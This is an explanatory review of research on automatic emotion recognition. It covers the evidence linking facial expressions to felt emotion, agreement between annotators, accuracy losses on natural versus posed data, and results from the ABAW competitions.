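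Even professional actors, who want to be understood, do not use a distinct expression for each emotion. According to *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, actors who posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios used variable facial movements for 13 emotion categories. Only the expressions for fear, happiness and surprise were moderately reliable and specific.

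A made-up example shows why the missing false-positive rates matter. Suppose a man is angry 5% of the time and scowls in 23% of his angry moments, the higher of the two meta-analytic averages. If he also scowls in 1% of all other moments, because he is concentrating or the sun is in his eyes, 55% of his scowls mean anger. If he scowls in 5% of other moments, only 19% do, so a system that detected scowls perfectly and labelled each one as anger would be wrong about four times out of five.

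The premise that the link between emotion and expression holds across people and situations has the oldest supporting evidence. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes a famous study in which members of a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea showed how they would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans recognised these expressions with high accuracy, and the Papua New Guinean participants reliably recognised Americans' poses. More recent work covers more emotions. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* reports that people in six countries gave matching labels to the expressions for 12 emotion concepts, including boredom, pain and triumph.

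These results concern the shared meaning of poses. They do not show what a grieving face does, because the participants had not actually lost a child. The expressions people pose also depend on how researchers ask for them. *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* compared the faces participants made when copying photographs of standard expressions with those they made when acting out emotional scenarios. Copying produced clear expressions of the target emotions, but acting did so only for happiness and surprise.

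The strongest evidence from ordinary life comes from *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020), a study of 6 million online videos from 144 countries. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) explains the method. Untrained annotators labelled the expressions in video clips, and the researchers trained a network on those labels. Other networks identified what each video was about, such as a wedding, fireworks or a practical joke. The researchers then calculated how strongly each of 16 expressions was associated with each context in 12 world regions and compared the regions. About 70% of the associations were shared. Expressions that people link with awe were more common in videos with fireworks, and those they link with triumph were more common in videos of sport.

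A network that recognises a wedding partly by its smiling guests would produce such associations by itself. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the analysis on a separate 3 million videos, identifying the context only from text such as titles and descriptions, and the result held.

Lisa Feldman Barrett, the first author of the 2019 review, raised other objections in a commentary that Cosmos' *Do facial expressions transcend culture?* summarises. The annotators chose emotion words such as "anger" instead of describing movements such as a scowl, they saw the faces in context, and they all came from India. Cowen added that every culture in the study had internet access, so expressions may have spread through globalisation. The study is good evidence that similar-looking expressions turn up in similar situations around the world, but it has no self-reports, so it leaves open what the people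 in the videos felt.

Cowen and colleagues collected self-reports in 2024, and their results partly support both sides. They used people's facial reactions to a video to predict the average feeling it evoked. The correlation between predicted and reported feeling was 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan when the prediction used many viewers' reactions, but 0.26 and 0.14 when it used one viewer's. These figures probably overstate slightly how well faces reveal feelings, because the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively so that others could understand their feelings. Cowen and several co-authors work at Hume AI, a company with a commercial interest in reading expressions.

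The same experiment shows how the link between expressions and feelings can seem to disappear across cultures. The predictions of a model fitted to American faces had a correlation of 0.01 with reported feelings in Japan. After the researchers adjusted each country's expressions to the same average and spread, the correlation rose to 0.67. Japanese participants mostly made similar movements, but weaker ones. Cowen and colleagues conclude that expressions have largely the same meaning in both countries, but that their data do not support treating facial movements as diagnostic of a person's emotion.

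By the middle of the 2020s, the two camps disagreed less about the facts than the titles of their papers suggest. Dawel and colleagues cite both camps and describe the link between feelings and facial expressions as real but "weak and variable". Some evolutionary theorists no longer claim that every evolved emotion needs a universal facial expression. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* lists jealousy, envy and regret as emotions that seem to have no distinctive one. Jessica Tracy, a co-author of the 2023 reply, and colleagues proposed in 2019 that researchers record voice, head and body along with the face, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*.

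### How far annotators agree

If a system aims only to recognize perceived emotion, the dispute about feelings doesn't affect its score, but disagreement between observers does. Adults shown a standard set of posed photographs choose the intended emotion out of six about 80% of the time, according to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*. *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* (2026) cites an average agreement of about 60% between annotators labeling natural faces.

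The gap between those two figures is smaller than it looks, because the first compares one person with a fixed answer and the second compares two people who can both be wrong. If two annotators each chose the intended label 80% of the time and made independent errors, they would agree with each other only about 65% of the time.

Agreement on valence and arousal varies with the material. Kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both measure agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *Emotional Voice Messages (EMOVOME) database* (2024) reports kappas from 0.61 to 0.75 for valence in spontaneous voice messages, after the researchers reduced the scale to positive, neutral and negative. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) reports alphas of 0.58 for valence and 0.50 for arousal in customer-service conversations.

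For Aff-Wild, Kollias and colleagues found an average correlation between annotators of 0.47 for valence and 0.46 for arousal. Among the traces that the two selectors kept, the averages were 0.71 and 0.70. Part of that increase must come from discarding careless traces, but some may come from discarding honest minority opinions, which raises agreement without making the label more correct.

### The limit that disagreement sets

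Suppose that every annotator's trace consists of a shared signal and an independent error. If the average correlation between two annotators is ρ, and the label is the mean of N traces, then:

reliability of the label = N × ρ / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

highest attainable correlation = √(reliability of the label)

A system that reproduced the shared signal perfectly would still miss the errors left in the label, and the second line gives its score. The CCC can never be higher than the ordinary correlation, so the limit applies to it too. With the two Aff-Wild figures for valence, the limits are:

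| Traces averaged | Limit if ρ = 0.47 | Limit if ρ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

A system can therefore score well above the correlation between two annotators, because an average of traces is less noisy than any single trace. The table also shows that disagreement between annotators explains only some of the loss in natural settings. EmoNet's valence CCC of 0.21 on ABAW's videos is far below every limit in the table, and annotators would have to agree extremely poorly for their errors to be the main cause.

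Accuracy on emotion categories has a similar limit. If two annotators agree on 60% of pictures and their errors are independent, each gives the shared answer about 77% of the time. Even a perfect system would then score about 77% against one annotator's labels. Posed pictures are labeled with the emotion the actor was told to show, so annotator error doesn't lower the limit, although poor acting can.

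The limit is much lower for felt emotion, at least for one person at a time. Cowen and colleagues calculated that one American's reaction to a video carried only 14.5% of the variance in expression that mattered for predicting the average feeling. The correlation from a single face therefore could not have exceeded 0.38, the square root of 0.145, and the measured value was 0.26. They could not calculate a similar limit for predicting a person's own report, because they did not know how consistently people report their feelings.

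These limits all assume that annotators' errors are independent. If every observer takes an embarrassed smile for happiness, agreement is perfect and the calculated limit is 1, but the label does not match what the person felt.

### Predicting the disagreement

Some researchers now treat disagreement between raters as information instead of averaging the ratings. A face that every rater places at 0.1 on the valence scale differs from one that half of them rate as pleasant and half as unpleasant, even if the average is the same.

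Pinitas and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, trained small networks to predict both the mean of the raters' scores (μ) and their standard deviation (σ) for each three-second stretch of a recording. They rescale all ratings to run from 0 to 1 and convert the two predictions into a Beta distribution, a flexible curve on that interval with two parameters:

φ = μ(1 − μ) / σ² − 1, α = μφ, β = (1 − μ)φ

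If the predicted mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.2, φ is 5, α is 3 and β is 2, which gives a broad hump covering most of the scale. With a standard deviation of 0.1, α is 13.8 and β is 9.2, and the hump is much narrower. The curve also gives the median, quartiles and skew without further training.

Pinitas and Maglogiannis tested the method on people who were not in the training data. On SEWA, the best CCC was 0.80 for the mean of the arousal ratings and 0.65 for their spread. On RECOLA, which contains recordings of people solving a problem together remotely, the best CCC for spread was 0.28 for valence and 0.07 for arousal. SEWA is the more natural dataset, so natural recordings do not always give lower scores. The difference may come from the measurements supplied with each dataset, since the visual ones were almost useless on RECOLA but accounted for most of the performance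 on SEWA.

The systems mostly failed to predict the finer details of annotators' disagreement. For skew, a measure of whether the ratings lean to one side, the CCC was close to zero on RECOLA and at most about 0.3 on SEWA. The SEWA labels in this experiment came from three annotators, too few to show much about the shape of a distribution. Even the spread is a rough estimate with so few raters, which limits how well any system can predict it.

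*Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* replaces the single label of each AffectNet face with a distribution over emotion categories, which a program assigns automatically. No correct answer exists for such a distribution, so to check the result, the researchers had people use sliders to mark how much of each of seven emotions they saw in a face, then scaled the marks to add up to 1.

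*AffectFlow-DINO* (2026), an entry to an ABAW challenge, likewise predicts a range of possible values for an ambiguous face. But the challenge compares the prediction for each frame with a single correct value, so a system gets no credit for predicting that observers would disagree.

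## Accuracy on posed and natural faces and voices

Systems may score lower on natural faces than on posed ones because natural faces are harder to read, or because the tests differ in some other way. A comparison can separate these explanations only if it uses the same system, categories, metric and kind of label for both. Few published comparisons meet all four conditions.

### Why 97% and 43% do not measure a loss

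In *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* (Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues, 2020), FACET, a commercial program that labels facial expressions, was right on 97% of the posed clips in the Cohn-Kanade database (CK). *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 43% for Former-DFER, a research model, on MAFW, a collection of uncontrolled video.

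The two scores come from different systems, so the 54-point gap between them does not measure the effect of leaving the laboratory. FACET chose between six emotions and Former-DFER between eleven, so random guessing would score about 17% and 9% respectively. The labels differ too. According to *OpenAHBU* (2026), CK+, the extended version of the database, contains 593 sequences from 123 people who performed prescribed action units and combinations of them. Each sequence runs from a neutral face to the peak of the expression. MAFW's labels are observers' judgements. Only the metric matches, because the weighted average recall that researchers report for MAFW equals accuracy.

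Adding a single category can change a score noticeably. Georgiou and colleagues list five systems tested on AffectNet both with and without contempt, and including it lowered their accuracy by 2.7 to 4.6 points. Scores also depend on how the data are divided. On FER-2013, a set of small greyscale photographs, the highest score in their tables is 80.72%, from a system tested with cross-validation instead of the official test set. The best score on the official test set is 74.09%.

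EST, a video model from 2023, scores 92.50% on MMI, a laboratory collection, and 54.26% on AFEW, a set of film clips. But its developers trained it separately on each dataset, so the scores come from two systems with the same design, one choosing between six categories and the other between seven. They show how hard each dataset is for a model trained on it, not how much accuracy a laboratory-trained system loses on film clips. Published tables rarely report that loss. Of the 185 results that Georgiou and colleagues tabulate for individual tasks, 184 come from training and testing on the same dataset.

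In the Emotion Recognition in the Wild (EmotiW) challenges, which began in 2013, teams labeled short film clips from the Acted Facial Expressions in the Wild (AFEW) dataset with one of seven categories. The challenges moved research away from frontal faces in even light, although the people on screen were still acting. AFEW is now mainly of historical interest. Only one of the 16 video models in the review's table has an AFEW score, while 14 have a score on DFEW, a newer collection that also comes from films. Scores on DFEW rise from 53.54% for C3D, a network design from 2015, to 77.51% for a 2024 model that also uses sound.

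### One program on 14 databases

Krumhuber and colleagues came much closer to a fair comparison by running the same program, FACET, on 3,812 clips of the six basic emotions from 14 databases. Nine of the databases contain posed expressions, and five contain induced ones, which the researchers call spontaneous. FACET scores every emotion in every frame, and the researchers took the emotion with the largest share of a clip's total score as the program's answer. FACET was right on 70.3% of the posed clips and 44.5% of the induced ones.

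All 14 databases come from laboratories. FACET therefore lost 26 points before webcams, street noise or bad lighting could play any part.

FACET's accuracy varied widely by database, from 34% to 97% on the posed ones and from 26% to 58% on the induced ones. Its lowest posed score was on GEMEP, in which actors play out emotional scenarios. It scored higher on UT Dallas, the easiest induced database, than on four of the posed ones. The two posed databases on which it scored 97%, CK and ADFES, consist of very clear, directed expressions, and FACET's developers may have trained it on CK, which many laboratories use. Without those two, its average posed score would be about 60%, and the gap between its posed and induced averages would be about 16 points.

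Part of the gap arises because induced faces match the standard expression for each emotion less closely than posed faces do. The researchers scored each clip on how well its action units fit that standard pattern. Posed clips averaged 50.8 and induced clips 34.3, and the score accounted for about 26% of the variation in whether FACET was right. This evidence is partly circular because FACET also measured the action units, so misreading a face would lower both the match score and FACET's accuracy. Tilted heads and sideways movement were also associated with more errors, and the induced clips contained more movement and smaller faces.

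Some of the errors may come from the labels rather than from FACET, because an induced clip is scored against the emotion that the database makers assigned to it. In three of the induced databases, FACET labelled between 50% and 91% of the fear and surprise clips as happiness. It may have misread those faces, but people also laugh when something startles them. A program that detects a smile in such a clip is marked wrong even though it described the face correctly.

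### Eight programs and fourteen people

*A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* covers more programs but only two databases, BU-4DFE, which has posed expressions, and UT Dallas, which has induced ones. Fourteen volunteers watched 937 clips, about half from each database, and picked one of the six basic emotions or "no/other emotion". They chose the expected label 72.5% of the time. The eight programs averaged 53.9%, ranging from 48.4% for CrowdEmotion's FaceVideo to 61.9% for FACET.

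These figures combine posed and induced clips. The researchers report that the two best programs were nearly as accurate as people on the posed clips, and that most programs were less accurate on the induced ones. On a separate measure, whether a program gave higher confidence scores to its right answers than to its wrong ones, four of the eight did better on the induced clips. Krumhuber and colleagues' larger test gives separate figures for one of the programs, FACET, which scored 68% on the posed clips of BU-4DFE and 58% on the induced clips of UT Dallas.

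The 10-point loss is probably an underestimate, because the two sets contain different mixes of emotions. BU-4DFE is balanced, but the UT Dallas sample had 196 clips of happiness, 119 of disgust, 101 of surprise, 38 of sadness, 13 of fear and 3 of anger. A program that always answered "happiness" would score 42% on the UT Dallas sample and 17% on BU-4DFE. Programs also recognise happiness best, so this mix probably raises their scores on the induced clips.

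The UT Dallas labels also differ from those of the other induced databases because the database's makers picked out the expressive moments and judged which emotion each showed. A face that observers chose because it looked disgusted should be easier to label than one recorded while the person watched a disgusting film, which may be why UT Dallas had the highest accuracy of the five induced databases.

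### How far people's accuracy falls

People also recognize emotions less accurately in unposed faces. Krumhuber and colleagues showed 162 of their clips to 124 people, who divided 100 points of confidence among the six emotions, "other" and "neutral". People were right on 65.1% of the clips and FACET on 65.4%, and both did better on posed clips. Viewers rated the posed expressions as more intense (4.5 on a seven-point scale, against 3.7) and less natural. They were less accurate on expressions that looked more natural.

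For *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions* (2025), Cong, Yurdum and colleagues removed another difference between posed and spontaneous clips by filming the same people for both. Forty Dutch adults first described events in their lives that had made them feel anger, disgust, fear, sadness, joy, pride, compassion or love. They then showed, without speaking, how they would express each emotion to someone they knew. Afterwards they chose the few seconds of video that best represented each expression. Another 470 Dutch adults watched the clips without sound and picked one of the eight emotions for each. The researchers repeated the experiment in China with 39 people on film and 438 viewers.

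| Viewers | Posed clips | Unposed clips | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 32.5% | 18.7% | 12.5% |
| China | 40.2% | 18.7% | 12.5% |

In both countries, viewers were only about 6 points better than guessing on the unposed clips, compared with 20 and 28 points on the posed ones. In the unposed clips, joy was still fairly recognisable in the Netherlands, at 32%, but neither group reliably recognised anger, disgust, fear or sadness. A third study, in which 1,500 viewers judged faces from both countries, found the same pattern.

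Several features of the design probably made the unposed clips especially hard to read. The people in them were talking, which moved their mouths, and viewers couldn't hear the words. The Dutch storytellers also rated the emotion as weaker while telling the story than during the original event (5.6 against 8.0 out of 10). These clips show emotion induced by telling a story at a researcher's request, and it is not known whether faces in daily life are easier or harder to read.

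Cong and colleagues point out that posed clips are still labelled with the emotion requested, while unposed clips are labelled with the emotion felt. Researchers can give both the same kind of label only if they use observers' judgements or coded movements for both.

A program that named the felt emotion in 19% of such clips would do about as well as people who share the speaker's language and culture. Comparisons of people and software on other clips have had mixed results. People did much better than the commercial programs on the 937 clips, but about as well as FACET on the 162. *Emotion recognition from posed and spontaneous dynamic expressions*, an abstract on the website of iMotions, which distributed FACET, reports that software was better than people on posed expressions and similar on spontaneous ones.

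People seem to have the clearest advantage over software when expressions are faint. *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* describes an earlier test of CERT, FACET's predecessor. CERT recognised 89% of intense, stereotypical expressions but only 21% of subtle ones, while people recognised 88% and 79%. Training on strong expressions is a likely cause.

### Moving a face system from one dataset to another

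The programs in these experiments were finished products, and outsiders did not know exactly what data they were trained on. In cross-dataset tests, researchers choose the training data themselves. *Graph-Attention Network with Adversarial Domain Alignment for Robust Cross-Domain Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) follows a typical plan. The researchers start from RAF-DB, a labelled collection of faces from the internet, and test on five other datasets, including the laboratory sets CK+ and JAFFE (posed photographs of Japanese women). They map every dataset to the same seven labels so that the categories match.

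Systems that train and test on RAF-DB, a set of varied internet pictures, usually score between 85% and 92%. The cross-dataset results that Georgiou and colleagues collected include accuracies of 71.32% on CK+ and 50.23% on JAFFE after training on RAF-DB. Accuracy falls even though the posed faces in CK+ and JAFFE are less varied, so a large part of the loss comes from the change of dataset, in whichever direction. A system trained on RAF-DB hasn't seen the style of posing or the labelling rules of the other two datasets.

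Developers can now train a system on natural and laboratory data together. *OpenAHBU*, a toolkit for analysing faces, learns expression categories from six in-the-wild datasets and three laboratory ones.

Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026), in *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, measured how much accuracy drops when a system trained on one in-the-wild dataset is tested on another, without laboratory data. They trained three published systems on each of three internet collections, AffectNet, RAF-DB and ExpW, and tested every version on all three collections. The table shows accuracy and macro F1 for POSTER++, the best of the three systems.

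| Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 67% / 0.67 | 75% / 0.63 | 54% / 0.39 |
| RAF-DB | 49% / 0.47 | 92% / 0.87 | 52% / 0.39 |
| ExpW | 42% / 0.36 | 77% / 0.59 | 73% / 0.50 |

Comparing scores along a row is a misleading way to measure the loss in accuracy. The version trained on ExpW scored higher on RAF-DB (77%) than on its own dataset (73%), mostly because RAF-DB is easy. Comparing scores down a column keeps the test pictures the same and changes only the training data. Systems trained on other datasets scored 15 or 17 points lower on RAF-DB than a system trained on RAF-DB itself.

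The largest fall that Jamróz and colleagues highlight splits in the same way. DAN, another of the systems, scored 76% on RAF-DB after training there and 37% on ExpW, a loss of 39 points. But DAN scored only 60% on ExpW even when trained on ExpW, so about 16 of the 39 points reflect a harder test set and the other 23 the change of dataset. Across all three systems' 18 cross-dataset results, training on a different dataset lowered accuracy by an average of 17 points, with a range from 5 to 26.

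Every picture in this experiment came from the internet, and every dataset used the same seven category names. Jamróz and colleagues conclude that the average face for a given emotion differs between datasets because each team of annotators followed its own conventions, which would be a concept shift. Base rates also played a part. Many ExpW images are labeled "neutral", and POSTER++ overused that label on AffectNet after training on ExpW. Even when tested on ExpW itself, it reached a macro F1 of only 0.50 because it did badly on the rarest categories, anger, disgust and fear.

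In-the-wild datasets differ in difficulty, which is easy to see with general-purpose models that accept images, because the same model can be tested on every dataset without further training. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models exceeded 70% accuracy on RAF-DB and FERPlus, while the best reached about 50% on AffectNet and on SFEW 2.0, which consists of still images from films. Blurry pictures caused most of the errors. Most models recognised happiness more than 80% of the time and almost never recognised contempt. The best result for contempt was 20.49%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may do better, but the 20-point gap between these two groups of datasets is nearly as large as FACET's gap between posed and induced clips.

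### Actors' voices and podcasts

Speech researchers long relied on actors who recorded the same sentences in several emotions. These recordings are clean and balanced, and each emotion is usually easy to hear. According to *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026), natural speech differs in that the emotion is spontaneous, there is background noise, the speakers vary more, and some emotions are far more common than others.

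The Interspeech 2025 challenge on speech emotion recognition in naturalistic conditions tested systems on such material. The data came from MSP-Podcast, a collection of podcast recordings from the internet. *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (2025), which describes one entry, lists nine classes in the training data: neutral, happy, angry, disgust, sad, surprise, contempt, fear and "others". The organisers kept the test labels secret. In a separate task, systems predicted emotional attributes instead of categories.

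Ferreira, Gris and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Speech Emotion Recognition with Graph-Based Multimodal Fusion and Prosodic Features*, attribute the difficulty of natural speech to subtle emotion and unpredictable sound. Their system combined models of the audio with features from the words, because a person can say something plainly angry in a flat voice. Clips on which the annotators could not agree are also difficult because they have no single correct answer. *Top-tier Framework* reports keeping such clips and training on them.

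Even podcast collections are selected samples of speech. *ABHINAYA* (2025) cites an earlier article on building a balanced collection "by retrieving emotional speech from existing podcast recordings". Searching for emotional passages gives developers more examples of anger and fear than they would find in phone calls or conversations at home. Podcast speakers also know that they have an audience.

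Comparing a score from this challenge with one from an acted collection would repeat the mistake of comparing CK with MAFW. Acted collections commonly have fewer categories, their labels come from instructions to actors instead of from listeners, and many published scores come from tests on speakers who were also in the training data. Entrants also trained their systems on podcasts, so their scores measure how hard natural speech is for a system trained on it, and do not measure transfer from acted speech.

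Michael and colleagues moved the frustration classifier from acted dialogue to real patient calls. This gives a better estimate of the transfer loss because the categories and the metric stayed the same. Balanced accuracy fell by 4 to 15 points. That is less than FACET's 26 points, but choosing between two answers is an easier task, and a 15-point fall removed more than half of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

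### How much a second signal helps

When a face is ambiguous, the voice may settle the question, so combining signals ought to help most with natural emotion. D'Mello and Kory (2015), in *A Review and Meta-Analysis of Multimodal Affect Detection Systems*, found the opposite in 90 systems that used two or three signals, most often face and voice. They compared each combined system with its own best single signal:

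gain = 100 × (combined accuracy − best single accuracy) / best single accuracy

Combining signals improved accuracy over the best single signal by an average of 12.7% for acted data, 8.19% for induced data and 4.59% for natural data, meaning emotion that was neither acted nor induced. Each gain compares two accuracies from the same study, so both use the same categories, labels and metric. The gains are relative, so if the best single signal has an accuracy of 60%, a gain of 12.7% raises it to 67.6% and a gain of 4.59% raises it to 62.8%.

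The difference between acted and natural data is statistically reliable, but induced data does not differ reliably from either. Only 18 of the 90 systems used natural data, and the type of data explained just 8% of the variation in the gains. Because 62% of the systems had the same people in their training and test data, both the single and the combined accuracies are probably higher than they would be for people the systems had not been trained on.

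D'Mello and Kory attribute the pattern to actors exaggerating an emotion, such as anger, in the face and voice at once, so that the two signals support each other. In natural emotion, the signals are only loosely connected. They cite an experiment in which people rarely smiled when they posed frustration, but smiled in 90% of instances of natural frustration. A system trained on posed frustration would treat those smiles as evidence against frustration, even if the voice clearly expressed it.

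The systems in the meta-analysis date from 2004 to 2013, before current neural networks, so their gains from a second signal may not carry over to newer systems. Among the newer video models that Georgiou and colleagues list, the best one with sound scores 77.51% on DFEW and the best one without sound scores 76.03%. The models differ in other ways too, and the clips come from films, so this difference only roughly indicates how much sound adds. A system with both a camera and a microphone can also continue when the face turns away or the person stops talking, an advantage that accuracy on complete recordings does not measure.

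## Valence, arousal and expression results in the ABAW competitions

In each ABAW competition, every team predicts labels for the same videos and the organisers score every entry by the same formula, so the entries are comparable. The results show how well systems recognise emotion in uncontrolled video after training on similar video.

### Aff-Wild2 and the rules

The challenges on valence, arousal and expressions use Aff-Wild2, a collection of YouTube videos. Valence and arousal labels cover 594 videos, with 2,993,081 frames of 584 people. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so the number of people is a better guide to the variety of the data. At 30 frames per second, the labelled video would last about 28 hours, or just under three minutes per person.

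Kollias and colleagues report that four experts rated these frames using the method of FEELTRACE, a tool its developers presented in 2000 for "recording perceived emotion in real time". The labels therefore record perceived rather than felt emotion.

The expression challenge uses 548 of the videos, which show 437 people. Seven experts labelled each frame with one of the eight categories. The organisers put 248 videos in the training set, 70 in the validation set and 230 in the test set. In both challenges, no person appears in more than one set.

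Each team may submit up to five sets of predictions. In the separate challenges, a team may train only on the kind of label it predicts, so a team predicting expressions cannot use valence, arousal or action unit labels. Teams may start from any model, including a private one, that was not trained on Aff-Wild2. A team with a large private collection of faces therefore has an advantage, and the ranking reflects the teams' data as well as their methods. Every team must publish its code and a paper, and the organisers check the code of the best entries for cheating.

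### From the 2017 challenge to the 11th edition

The series began in 2017 with the Aff-Wild challenge on valence and arousal at CVPR, a computer vision conference. The first numbered ABAW edition followed in 2020, and there were two events in each of 2022, 2024 and 2025 (ABAW, 2026). The organisers gradually added tasks, such as imitated emotions in 2024 and violence in 2025. The tenth edition, in June 2026, had six challenges.

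The 11th edition, held in Malmö in September 2026, had only two contests, one on ambivalence and hesitancy and one that combined valence, arousal, expressions and action units. The 10th is therefore the latest edition with separate contests for valence-arousal and for expressions.

### Why the winning scores fell between 2024 and 2026

The sixth edition, in 2024, and the tenth used the same numbers of training, validation and test videos and the same metrics. *The 6th Affective Behavior Analysis in-the-wild (ABAW) Competition* (Kollias, Tzirakis and colleagues, 2024) gives the 2024 results. The table shows the average CCC for valence and arousal and the macro F1 for expressions, all on the hidden test set.

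| | Valence-arousal, 2024 | Valence-arousal, 2026 | Expressions, 2024 | Expressions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.672 | 0.62 | 0.501 | 0.391 |
| Second | 0.581 | 0.58 | 0.363 | 0.386 |
| Third | 0.564 | 0.53 | 0.353 | 0.36 |
| Fourth | 0.561 | 0.52 | 0.341 | 0.32 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.201 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

The winning score fell in both contests between 2024 and 2026, by more than a fifth for expressions, but one team accounts for most of the fall. Netease Fuxi AI Lab, part of the Chinese games company NetEase, won all five challenges in 2024, beating the runner-up in expressions by 0.138, and is not among the leading teams of 2026. Without its 2024 entries, the best score would have risen from 0.581 in 2024 to 0.62 in 2026 for valence and arousal, and from 0.363 to 0.391 for expressions.

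Netease's system started from a masked autoencoder, a network that learns facial features by filling in hidden patches of images. The team trained the network on a large face dataset, fine-tuned it, added features from the audio and the spoken words, and combined several classifiers by voting. The size of the dataset probably mattered, but its effect cannot be separated from those of the other design choices in the 2024 results.

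HSEmotion, a team from Moscow, entered both the 2024 and 2026 competitions. Its valence-arousal score hardly changed, from 0.519 to 0.52, but its rank rose from sixth to fourth because fewer teams scored higher. Its expression score rose from 0.341 to 0.386, within 0.005 of first place. The team changed its methods between the two competitions, so its scores are an imperfect measure of change in the field, but they do not suggest that the field got worse.

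The organisers also changed how they prepare the images. They located and cropped faces with the RetinaFace detector in 2024 and with the detector in their own Behavior4All toolkit in 2026. Different detectors can include more or less of the forehead and chin, or miss different faces. Nobody has measured how the change affects the ranking, and teams may use their own detectors anyway. The expression baseline is 0.225 in both years, but this doesn't show that the change had no effect. Getting the same score to three decimals on new crops would be a coincidence, so the organisers may have reused the 2024 figure.

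The rankings also leave out some entrants. In 2024, 70 teams registered for the expression challenge and 40 submitted predictions. Of those 40, 16 scored below the baseline and 14 beat it but made incomplete submissions, which left ten in the ranking. The baseline is a simple system that uses an older face recognition network and trains only the last three layers on Aff-Wild2.

### The other editions, and the fall from validation to test

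For 2022, 2023 and 2025, the easiest scores to compare are those on the validation set, whose labels the teams can see. *HSEmotion Team at ABAW-10 Competition* (Savchenko and Tsypliakova, 2026) lists many of them. On expressions, macro F1 was 0.402 for Savchenko's 2022 entry, 0.446 for HSEmotion's 2025 entry and 0.474 for HSEmotion's best 2026 configuration. All three started from small networks trained to recognize expressions in AffectNet's photographs. The 2023 winner in valence and arousal fine-tuned a masked autoencoder, as Netease did a year later.

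Validation scores do not reliably predict which team will win. HSEmotion won the 2025 expression challenge with a validation score of 0.446, while the runner-up had 0.465. In that year's valence and arousal challenge, the winner had a validation CCC of 0.565 and the third-place team had 0.587.

Almost every system also does worse on the test set. If the 2024 and 2026 teams submitted the configurations with their best published validation scores, the falls were:

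| System | Task | Validation | Test | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Valence-arousal | 0.22 | 0.20 | 9% |
| HSEmotion, 2026 | Valence-arousal | 0.562 | 0.52 | 7% |
| RAS, 2026 winner | Valence-arousal | 0.658 | 0.622 | 5% |
| Baseline | Expressions | 0.25 | 0.225 | 10% |
| Netease, 2024 winner | Expressions | 0.556 | 0.501 | 10% |
| HSEmotion, 2026 | Expressions | 0.474 | 0.386 | 19% |
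| USTC-IAT-United, 2024 | Expressions | 0.444 | 0.353 | 20% |

The baseline's score also falls, although the organisers had little reason to tune it, so the test videos are probably somewhat harder. The two largest falls need another explanation. HSEmotion adjusted its output for each expression category using the values that gave the highest F1 on the validation set. These values partly fit the 70 validation videos rather than faces in general, so some of the gain from this adjustment, which raised the validation score from 0.387 to 0.414, may have disappeared on the test set.

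### How the 2026 winner combines face, behaviour and sound

RAS, a team from the Russian Academy of Sciences and ITMO University in St Petersburg, won the 2026 valence-arousal challenge. *Team RAS in 10th ABAW Competition* (Ryumina, Axyonov and colleagues, 2026) describes three models, one each for the face, visible behaviour and sound, and two ways of combining them.

The face model first finds the faces in every frame. Some videos show several people, so the researchers removed the wrong faces by hand. A network trained on ten emotion datasets then turns each face image into 256 numbers. A Transformer, a network that relates the items in a sequence to one another, processes windows of 400 frames and outputs valence and arousal for each frame. If the detector finds no face in a frame, the system uses the numbers from the nearest frame with a detected face.

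To analyse behaviour, RAS used Qwen3-VL, a general model that accepts pictures and text. The model received 16 frames from each video segment and an instruction to describe the person's valence and arousal from the face, posture, gestures, head movements and surroundings. RAS then passed a sequence of the model's internal numerical states, rather than the description, to a second network, which estimated valence and arousal over time.

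The audio model worked on four-second segments. Aff-Wild2's audio is often noisy, and the voice may belong to someone off camera, so RAS measured how long the person's mouth was open and discarded segments in which they were probably not speaking. A speech network already trained to recognize emotion in podcasts then estimated valence and arousal for each second.

The winning method combines face and behaviour in each frame by a weighted average. It calculates a score for each of the two signals and turns the scores into weights:

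face weight = 0.85 × e^(face score) / (0.85 × e^(face score) + 0.15 × e^(behaviour score))

The face and behaviour weights add up to 100%. If the two scores are equal, the face gets 85% of the weight. If the behaviour score is 2 points higher, behaviour gets about 57%. If one signal is missing, the other gets all the weight. The system then adds a few vectors that summarise the sound, which has no direct weight of its own, and a small network produces the final valence and arousal.

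Ryumina, Markitantov and colleagues (2026), in *From Faces to Behavior Analysis*, give scores for each model on both sets.

| Input | Validation CCC | Test CCC |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.619 | 0.543 |
| Behaviour, from the frames alone | 0.401 | 0.419 |
| Behaviour, from the frames and the instruction | 0.539 | 0.559 |
| Sound | 0.403 | 0.289 |
| Face, behaviour and sound, winning method | 0.658 | 0.622 |

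The combination scored higher than any single model on both sets, and its score fell by 0.036 from validation to test, about half as much as the face model's. The behaviour model scored slightly higher on the test set than on the validation set, and it beat the face model on the test set. RAS set the starting weights of 0.85 and 0.15 without access to the test labels, and these weights may give the face too much influence on new videos.

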